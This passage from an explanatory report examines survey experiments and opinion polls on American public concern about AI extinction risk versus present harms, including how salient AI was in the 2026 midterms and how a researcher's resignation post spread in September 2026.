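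Respondents rated the two kinds of risk about equally on impact. This is odd if the statements described anything close to the end of humanity, which should have a far greater impact than biased software. Perhaps people who thought a catastrophe was improbable also rated its impact lower, even though they were told to assume it had happened. If so, the impact rating is the least trustworthy of the three, and the only sign of distraction came from that rating.

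One group read only headlines about present harms, so the same data could also be used to test the reverse claim, that attention to present harms distracts people from existential risk. The article gives no figures for how those headlines affected ratings of existential risk.

### How far the result reaches

The experiments measured people's concern about present harms, but not how much attention they choose to pay to them. Hoes and Gilardi assigned each group its reading and then asked everyone about present harms, so nobody could ignore the subject. Outside an experiment, someone who has just read three articles on extinction may skip one about hiring software. This design would not detect a fall in attention like the one for climate change during the pandemic.

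The exposure was also very brief. Five headlines probably have less effect than months of coverage, and people may forget them by the next day. By 2024 the control group had lived through a year of public warnings about extinction, which may already have changed their views. The experiments therefore measure the effect of a few more headlines on people who had probably seen some before.

People's ratings also may not predict what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI system made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one study and 19.7 points more likely in another. But the versions of the conversation that changed opinions most did not reliably produce the most signatures. These studies did not concern AI risk, but a warning could likewise affect which petition people sign without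 changing their ratings of bias. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition on responsible AI among their 19 outcomes, but their article does not report how many people signed it.

The experiments are even less direct evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with the argument of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. It concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes words her claim carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

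The experiments provide almost no evidence on whether online arguments displace policy work, because participants read about one kind of risk at a time and no set of headlines showed one camp accusing the other of distracting from real risks.

The experiments have drawn little published criticism. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts the finding but objects to Hoes's tweet about it, which called existential risk "sci-fi doom". It adds that any bias she had would have worked against the result. This is a reasonable point in the result's favour, since a researcher who thinks little of extinction warnings had no obvious motive to clear them of blame. The only replication appears to be Study 3, by the same researchers.

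### Longer warnings

A newer experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), gave people much more to read. It mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for instance as "thinking", affects how people perceive it. The researchers recruited 900 Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most read neutral articles in one of two wordings, and the wording made little or no difference.

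Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major harms to society. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society as worse and were less confident that testing could make AI systems safe. Hou and colleagues calculated that the data on safety testing were about 37 times as likely if views had changed as if they had not (a Bayes factor of about 37). The evidence for a change in views of AI's effect on society was far stronger.

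Views on whether AI would replace human workers stayed about the same after people read the packet. The data were seven times as likely under no change as under a change. This is a little more evidence against distraction, though the questions were about whether AI could match doctors and teachers, not about how much people feared for their jobs. Loss of human control is central to most warnings about extinction, so it is more surprising that the results on it were inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked different questions on that subject before and after the reading, which may have hidden a change.

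The Doomsday results come from comparing the same people's answers before and after they read the packet. Hou and colleagues had no comparison group that read something else, so part of the shift could come from answering similar questions twice. The packet also combined extinction with other large harms, so it is unclear which of them made readers gloomier.

The loss of confidence in safety testing matters for policy because testing is one of the main things regulators can require. Readers who doubt that tests work might demand stricter ones or decide that rules are pointless, but Hou and colleagues did not ask which.

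### Which warnings people say would move them

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they campaign on the subject. They argue that the public must put pressure on politicians to regulate AI, and they ran the test to find messages that would help.

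The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and the participant picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

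A simple way to score a message is to subtract the "least" picks from the "most" picks and divide by the number of times the message appeared. If 100 people see a message, 40 pick it as most likely to move them and 15 as least likely, it scores (40 − 15) / 100 = 0.25. A score of zero means the message got equal numbers of "most" and "least" picks. With 1,063 people, each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance had little influence on the ranking.

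Jobs ranked first of the six themes. Children did nearly as well, and the three messages about children were the most consistent. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", and the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* repeats this. But in the detailed results, it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

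These results don't show how much any message influenced people, because MaxDiff ranks messages against each other and Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group that saw no message. The top-ranked message might have persuaded many people to act or hardly any. The ranking is also zero-sum, so it can't show whether one worry increases another.

Three messages are also a small sample of a whole theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real, did very badly. Without it, the theme's average would have been zero rather than negative. A different writer might have produced better messages about extinction, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style.

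In their own focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but seldom saw the danger as a political issue, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs may therefore do best in a survey and still bring few people to a campaign.

### The case against extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons to expect extinction messages to fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, and such reminders may make them cling more tightly to their existing beliefs. They underestimate exponential growth, so rapid AI progress seems unrealistic to them. They also remember and respond to things that relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. All three ideas come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply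 to AI.

The influence of the film *The Day After*, which showed an American town after a nuclear war, is hard for this theory to explain, because it changed public opinion in 1983 although nobody had lived through such a war. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. This is plausible, but it also suggests that a frightening event involving AI could make extinction feel less abstract. Their data predate the Hugging Face attack and the resignation post of 2026.

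Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but remained rare. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time, as did searches for "AI extinction", though by a smaller amount. Trippenbach and colleagues treat the rise in "AI extinction" searches as a by-product of the suicide story. If they are right, attention to a present harm spread slightly to existential risk, but search data alone cannot establish the cause.

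Reading about catastrophe changed people's views of AI in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Hou and colleagues. This is evidence against the strongest form of the argument, that most people reject such messages. But the participants were paid to read, and the experiments don't rule out the weaker claim that few people would seek out warnings of extinction or act on them.

Trippenbach and colleagues worry about catastrophe, but they recommend that campaigners start with jobs, children and relationships. Campaigners would then push for measures such as safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This advice goes against the message that many people in AI safety prefer, so wishful thinking about extinction warnings can't explain it. But the researchers have an interest in showing that some kind of public campaign would work.

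They also acknowledge that the plan could fail because politicians might stop at parental controls or age limits for chatbots. The public would then feel reassured, though nobody would have built the means to deal with more dangerous systems. Although they recommend talking about present harms, their concern is a version of the claim that attention to present harms displaces attention to existential risk.

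### Other frames and party cues

Framing, or presenting a subject so that one aspect of it stands out, can change support for AI without any mention of extinction. In an earlier American experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found that people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than those who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures, including menacing AIs from films, had no effect by themselves.

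Good news about AI may weaken support for regulation more than warnings about a competing risk do. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, reduced their support for regulation and increased their support for subsidising AI. Industry advertising may therefore do more than Hinton's warnings of catastrophe to reduce public concern about AI's energy use.

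No known experiment on AI has used party cues, which tell people which party supports or opposes a policy. The closest substitute is a trade experiment in which Ma and Miles (2025) told Americans where the parties stood on an imaginary free trade agreement. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it.

AI may be less exposed to this effect for now. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that AI was not a polarised issue, although trust in scientists differed by party. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a survey analysis rather than an experiment, found that support depended more on whether people thought existing rules went far enough than on partisan cues. But party leaders have more room to polarise an issue that is not yet partisan,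 and the trade result suggests that support for a bill could then drop quickly among voters of whichever party opposed it.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements on AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. The statements differed in content as well as author, so the comparison does not show whether the names influenced their answers.

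### Hearing experts disagree

No experiment on AI appears to have tested whether watching experts argue makes people less trusting of them or less willing to support regulation. Either effect would strengthen the complaint that online arguments distract from real risks. The closest evidence comes from a public event where the audience heard arguments on both sides, though without a quarrel.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might understand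 human values because they learn from human writing.

Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar permanent loss of power if companies went on largely unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 percent. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, because 61 percent of respondents did not change their answer and the survey offered only seven broad ranges. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

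People also became more confident in their estimates, and the share who strongly agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent. So counterarguments did not leave this audience confused or indifferent. But these people had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, the surveys had no control group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The surveys also included no questions about present harms, so they did not test whether concern about one risk displaced concern about the other.

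Kestin's questions also did not resemble the exchanges on X, where people question each other's motives and intelligence. An experiment on these arguments could use real posts. One group would read a warning about extinction, another a warning about biased software, a third both warnings, and a fourth both warnings with the insults the two camps added. Comparing the third and fourth groups' trust in researchers and support for a particular bill would separate the effect of hostility from the effect of hearing about two risks at once.

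## Opinion polls on concern and importance

Since 2021, Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, has asked adults in the United States how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. They can answer "more concerned than excited", "more excited than concerned", or "equally concerned and excited". Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results so far.

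| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the increase in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023. Millions of people first tried ChatGPT around then, and the pause letter and the extinction statement came out in the same months, so the series can't show which of these mattered. Over the next three years the share of concerned adults hardly changed. The latest survey ended on 28 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation.

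The 2021 question was worded slightly differently, referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and beginning with a short definition, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The difference in wording probably had little effect, since the answers in 2021 and 2022 were almost identical and the jump came later.

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed flat overall, but it rose from 42 to 55 percent among those under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64. The share of adults who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026.

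### Concern in the autumn of 2026

Several pollsters surveyed the public again within weeks of Coxon's post. Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 4,506 adults online, including 3,526 registered voters, in the six days to 5 October. About 62 percent of the voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, a similar share to August 2025. The September coverage may have frightened people, but it did not noticeably increase the number who thought a catastrophe was possible. The question may have missed a rise in concern, though, because people who already thought a catastrophe was possible and now think it much more likely would give the same answer as before.

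The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Boston 25 News reported that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the speed was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

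ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October about particular dangers of AI. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent of it eliminating many jobs, 62 percent of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54 percent of greater economic inequality. Human extinction ranked last of the five dangers, at 33 percent.

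The share of Americans who fear a catastrophe from AI depends heavily on the question asked. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac University poll from September in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely. A Fox News poll of 1,004 voters, completed on 2 March, found a share between these two.

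| Poll in 2026 | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| ABC, *Post* and Ipsos, October | There is a high risk of extinction | 33% |
| Fox News, February–March | Extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans | 52% |
| Reuters and Ipsos, October | AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% |
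| Quinnipiac, September | Somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Saying that something could happen is a much weaker claim than saying it is likely. Poll results also depend on which answers a pollster adds together. Roser writes that 73 percent of Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival, which is a reasonable reading of the Quinnipiac poll. But that figure includes the 35 percent who were "somewhat concerned", many of whom may think the risk is tiny. Only 38 percent were very concerned, which is close to the 33 percent who saw a high risk in October.

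Offering a middle answer also affects a poll's results. The Cook Political Report, an elections newsletter, polled voters in 37 closely contested districts before the midterms. Common Dreams' *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants* reports that 64 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 31 percent were more excited than concerned. These add up to 95 percent, so few people can have given any other answer.

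Concerned people outnumber excited ones by two to one in the Cook poll and by more than five to one in Pew's. Voters in the Cook poll's districts may differ from other Americans, but the most likely explanation for the difference is that many people who choose Pew's middle answer would lean towards excitement if they had to pick a side. Pew's question makes enthusiasm look rarer than it is, and the Cook question makes people's views look more settled than they are. Roser compared five polls with different wordings and found more negative than positive views in all of them, so the negative lean doesn't depend on the wording.

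### Whether fear of extinction replaces other worries

If concern about existential risk reduced concern about present harms, people who fear extinction should worry less than others about jobs, fraud or bias. A cross-tabulation, which shows how people who gave one answer responded to another question, would test this directly. No pollster appears to have published one for these worries, although any of them could produce it from data they already hold.

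The published totals still rule out the most extreme possibility. In the Reuters and Ipsos poll, 62 percent of voters thought AI could endanger humankind and 84 percent saw it as a threat to American workers. Take 100 such voters. Only 16 of them see no threat to workers. Even if all 16 were among the 62 who fear for humankind, the other 46 would hold both views:

62 − (100 − 84) = 46

So at least 46 of the 62 (about three-quarters) also see AI as a threat to workers. This group could still be less worried about workers than other voters are, because at that minimum all the other 38 would see a threat to workers. But most people who fear for humankind are clearly still thinking about jobs.

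The same calculation doesn't help with the ABC poll, because its percentages are lower. In that poll, 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction and 65 percent saw a high risk to jobs, so the share who saw both could be anything from zero to 33 percent. If the two beliefs were unrelated, it would be about 21 percent (0.33 × 0.65). A published figure well above 21 percent would suggest that people who worry about one risk are more likely to worry about the other, while a figure well below it would help the case made by critics of extinction warnings.

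In the ABC poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to worry about both extinction and nearer harms. Forty percent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 percent of Republicans. The gap was 66 to 36 percent for inequality and 68 to 55 percent for people losing the ability to decide for themselves. This pattern is consistent with the survey experiments, in which extinction headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. It is weaker evidence than a cross-tabulation, because the Democrats who fear extinction may not be the ones who fear inequality.

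The five dangers in the ABC results did not include biased decisions, which Gebru and Buolamwini have done most to publicise. Pollsters in 2026 asked mostly about jobs, loss of control and data centres. Their figures don't show whether fear of extinction has reduced concern about bias.

### How important voters say AI is

Most Americans are worried about AI, but few put it near the top when they have to choose among issues. Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in October how important each of 16 issues was to their vote in the midterm elections. AI came eleventh, just behind abortion and gun policy and slightly ahead of the environment, with 44 percent calling it very important. The economy came first, at 84 percent.

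Pew let voters rate any number of issues as very important. AI's share falls steeply when voters may name only two or three. The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports first and second choices from a list of 16 issues. The Rainey Center, a policy organisation, polled from 10 to 14 September, just after Coxon resigned.

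| Poll | What voters did | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Listed their two top issues | 6% |
| Puck, July | Chose a first and a second issue | 4% |
| Rainey Center, September | Chose their top three issues | 12% |
| Pew Research Center, October | Rated each of 16 issues | 44% "very important" |

Each pollster asked for something different, so these figures don't show importance rising from 6 to 44 percent between June and October. A rough correction is to divide each figure by the number of choices respondents had. If everyone used all their choices, AI received about 3 percent of them in The Argument's poll, 2 percent in Puck's and 4 percent in the Rainey Center's. On that basis AI gained little by mid-September, though people name an issue third more readily than first.

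The list can hide an issue completely. The Marquette Law School Poll (2026) asked adults in July for their most important issue, and AI was not among the ten it reported. Inflation and the cost of living came first, with 35 percent. Long lists also divide people who share a worry. In Puck's poll, a voter afraid that AI will take her job could choose "jobs and the economy", which 22 percent picked first or second, and her answer would then not count towards AI.

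Asking about AI alone has the opposite effect. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters in Quinnipiac's September poll were more likely to back a candidate who supported stricter AI guardrails. The voters did not have to weigh guardrails against other priorities, so many of them might still vote for a candidate who opposes guardrails but promises cheaper groceries.

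The Argument's poll most clearly shows the gap between worrying about AI and treating it as a top issue. In that poll, 25 percent of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction but did not list AI as a top issue. About 2 percent of voters expected extinction and did list AI, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen listed AI. Rounding makes both fractions uncertain, but expecting extinction seems to have had surprisingly little effect on whether people treated AI as a political priority.

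Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. That fits the campaign research in which messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction. Some voters may also doubt that any candidate could do much about the danger, or may tell a pollster it is "likely" without having thought hard about what it would mean.

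### The reported jump in September

The best-known claim about the surge of September 2026 comes from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm run by David Shor that mainly advises Democrats. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) reports that Blue Rose found that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year. He links the change to Coxon's post and the weeks of coverage after it. He gives no percentages, so his article doesn't show how important AI had become by the end of that week.

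In a survey of 8,559 people from 22 to 25 January, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the previous year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* describes a later Blue Rose poll in which AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. AI was already gaining importance months before Coxon resigned.

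AI can rank low among voters' concerns and still rise sharply. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2 percent of voters called AI their most important issue in September 2025 and 3 percent did a year later. If the figure then reached 5 percent within a week, AI would have gained twice as much in that week as in the previous year, but 95 percent of voters would still have named something else. Comparing the week with the year makes the rise sound enormous, but its size depends on how much the figure rose in that year.

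If salience rose in September while the share of people who feared for humankind stayed at about 62 percent, the coverage mainly led people to give an existing worry higher priority. Repeating the January ranking of all 39 issues would show which ones AI overtook. Without that, the jump isn't evidence that AI displaced any particular issue.

### What voters said after the election

Two surveys of voters in the 3 November midterm elections seem to conflict. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports on a poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, in which 1 percent of voters named AI as what drove their vote. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option". In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters called data centres a major factor, though not the most important one.

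The polls asked different questions, which explains most of the difference. Cygnal's 1 percent is a share of what drove people's votes, whereas voters in the exit poll could call several things a major factor. According to CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, so a subject that just over half call a major factor is well down the list. When the same voters had to pick one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

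Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of concern about AI risk, because people can vote against a data centre over its noise or water use without having any view on superintelligence. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. The environment was mentioned by 28 percent, quality of life by 15 percent and higher bills by 10 percent. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

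The same researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after taking party and ideology into account. They suggest that the issue helped Democrats win. But they measured views on data centres and voting plans at the same time, in August, so people may have turned against data centres partly because their preferred candidates had. Buchanan did find one sign of demand for action on AI. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

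### How pollsters find people

The best polls choose people at random, which is harder than it sounds. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how it recruits its panel:

1. It draws a random sample of households from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90 to 98 percent of the population.
2. It posts each household a letter with a small payment, and selects the adult with the next birthday.
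3. It invites those who join to take later surveys, online or by telephone.

In November 2026, 89 percent of the panel members in the sample answered. But most people never join, and some drop out, so the response rate across all stages was only 3 percent. Pollsters then weight the answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, race and education. Weighting cannot correct for differences nobody has measured. If people who distrust technology also avoid surveys, even Pew's figures will overstate how positive the public is about AI.

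Opt-in panels, which anyone can join, usually have bigger problems. Roser left them out of his comparison, citing an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew found 3 percent when it put the same question to its random panel. Careless or dishonest answers distort small percentages most. If one respondent in twenty clicks at random, it hardly affects a figure of 62 percent but could badly distort one of 4 percent. Estimates of salience are therefore more easily distorted than estimates of concern.

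Blue Rose's January figures came from online panels. The jump it reported could still be accurate, because a panel that mismeasures the level by the same amount each week can still measure the change correctly. But people who take surveys online may spend more time online than other voters, which would have made them more likely to see Coxon's post and so exaggerated the rise.

The largest survey of the 2026 electorate mixed the two methods. The research firm SSRS ran it for AP, CBS News and other news organisations. The firm interviewed about 75,000 voters before election day, some from random samples and some from a panel that recruits through internet advertising, and planned about 25,000 more interviews at polling places. Checking respondents against voter records removes people who falsely claim to vote, but it doesn't make volunteers typical of other voters.

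### The gap between the parties

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) and the newer figures in Roser's article show how the positions reversed.

| More concerned than excited | 2023 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 59% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 46% | 51% | 56% |

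A Republican lead of 13 points became a Democratic lead of one point and then of seven. Given the sample sizes, the six-point change in the gap within a year is slightly more than chance would usually produce, so it is probably real but could be much smaller. The parties had only just drawn level when the University of Wisconsin–Madison found in October 2025 that AI was not a polarised issue.

The change of president in January 2025 may explain part of this. Donald Trump has strongly supported AI development, and 92 percent of Democrats in the ABC poll disapproved of how he was handling it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found a similar reversal in views on whether the government can regulate AI effectively. But party loyalty can't fully explain Democrats' concern, which had already risen from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023,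 under a Democratic president.

Democrats and Republicans seem to differ more on how important AI is than on how concerned they are about it. In Pew's October survey, 54 percent of voters who backed Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34 percent of those who backed Republicans. AI ranked ninth of the 16 issues among voters who backed Democrats and twelfth among those who backed Republicans. In the AP and NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, but only about half of Republicans did.

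Views on extinction may be following the same path. In the Fox News poll early in 2026, Republicans were among the groups most worried about AI taking control of humans, at 58 percent. By October they were much less likely than Democrats to see a high risk of extinction, though the questions differ too much to prove a reversal. Even so, Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports that 54 to 60 percent of Republicans in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio agreed with a milder statement, that AI could eventually pose a risk to human survival. One of the two groups behind that poll campaigns for strong AI rules.

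Majorities in both parties still want stricter regulation, with 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans in favour in the Reuters and Ipsos poll. About half of Americans in the ABC poll trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26 percent preferred the Democrats and 19 percent the Republicans. The two parties had been roughly level in April.

### Other countries

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked. Across the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 study, a median of 34 percent of people were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was 50 percent in the United States and Italy, and 16 percent in South Korea.

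Such comparisons are rough, because "concerned" and "excited" aren't equally strong words in every language. But the Italian figure suggests that a country can become as worried as the United States without being at the centre of an argument conducted largely in English on X. South Koreans are much less worried, even though their country is one of the most digitally connected in the world, so familiarity with technology does not by itself make people fear AI.

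## The resignation post of September 2026

Most accounts of the September 2026 surge start with a thread on X by Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had just left Anthropic. He specialised in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from huge amounts of text. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. Hardly anyone outside the two companies had heard of him, and according to *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*, a profile in the Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung, he had been active on X only since January.

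### The thread

Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on Tuesday 8 September. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that could improve itself. He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". He then denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private, in lines quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

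The rest of the thread dealt with causes and remedies. *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, a Croatian report in Dalmacija Danas, translates most of it. Coxon thought that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because they trusted nobody else to behave responsibly. He was hopeful about coordination, and thought incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace. He added that preventing a global race might take more drastic measures, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

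The thread contained no new technical evidence that AI is dangerous. Coxon was reporting what his colleagues believed, and he told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because he says he gave away no company secrets and only said in public what researchers discuss privately, according to a *Wall Street Journal* profile reprinted as Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

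### How far it spread

Coxon wrote the thread in advance and revised it several times with a friend. He hoped it would go "a bit viral", Kleine Zeitung reports, and asked about ten people to share it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, shared it with his 50,000 followers within ten minutes.

The post had 86 million views by Wednesday morning, according to Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*, and it passed 90 million within 24 hours. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) put the count at 169 million on 13 September. It was 173 million when Johnston checked twelve days later. More than half of the views came in the first day, and only about 2 percent after the first weekend.

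X counts a view each time it displays a post to somebody, whether or not that person reads it, so someone who scrolls past it on a phone and again on a laptop counts twice. Kleine Zeitung wrote that the message had reached 171 million people, but that figure is the number of views. If each person saw the post three times on average, 171 million views would mean 57 million people, and many of them would have read only a line or two.

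View counts are more useful for comparing posts. Paddo calculates that Coxon's post had 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's 2024 post announcing his resignation from OpenAI, where he had co-led work on controlling superintelligence. That would put Leike's post at about six million views.

What people chose to read, buy and fund is better evidence of attention than the 173 million displays. The *Wall Street Journal*, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, found that views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold that week, a record for the page. Nate Soares's publisher told him that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had sold more copies on the Wednesday than it usually sold in a week. Palisade Research, a safety non-profit funded mainly by grants, received several donations from individuals, including one of $40,000. Many people who had not been curious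 about extinction the week before became curious about it.

### Whether the press followed the post

The *Wall Street Journal* published its story about Coxon a few minutes before he posted his thread on X. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, reports that Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the newspaper before he posted anything. The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, says the story appeared just before 8 p.m. Eastern time on the Tuesday. The identification number of an X post encodes the time of posting, and the number in Lambert's link to the thread corresponds to 8.04 p.m. The usual account, in which an unknown researcher's warning went viral and journalists then noticed it, therefore has the order of events wrong.

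CNN's Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon the same evening. Bret Baier of Fox News spoke to him on Wednesday, and he also gave interviews to Axios, *Wired* and CBS. By then, news outlets were also reporting on the size of the post's audience. PBS News Hour gave the view count when it introduced the story on Wednesday, and on Thursday Fortune (2026) explained why the post had gone viral.

Press coverage appeared alongside the post on the first evening and followed it from the next morning. The thread would probably have reached far fewer people without the newspaper and CNN, and most of the later coverage would not have happened without the thread. Hilgartner and Bosk described attention in one arena leading to attention in another, and here that happened in both directions within hours. The episode is therefore a poor example of social media setting the agenda for newspapers, although people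 often cite it as one.

### Replies from the industry and from politicians

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic (alignment means getting AI systems to act as their developers intend), replied 83 minutes after the thread went up, judging by the two posts' ID numbers. He wrote that Coxon was correct, as Stanciuc (2026) reported the next morning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The Bhutanese quotes his statement that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and his estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade.

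Coxon described fears about the years up to 2030, while Hubinger's estimate extends to 2036. Paddo combines the two claims as "over 10% this decade", which makes Hubinger sound much more alarmed about the next few years than his words support.

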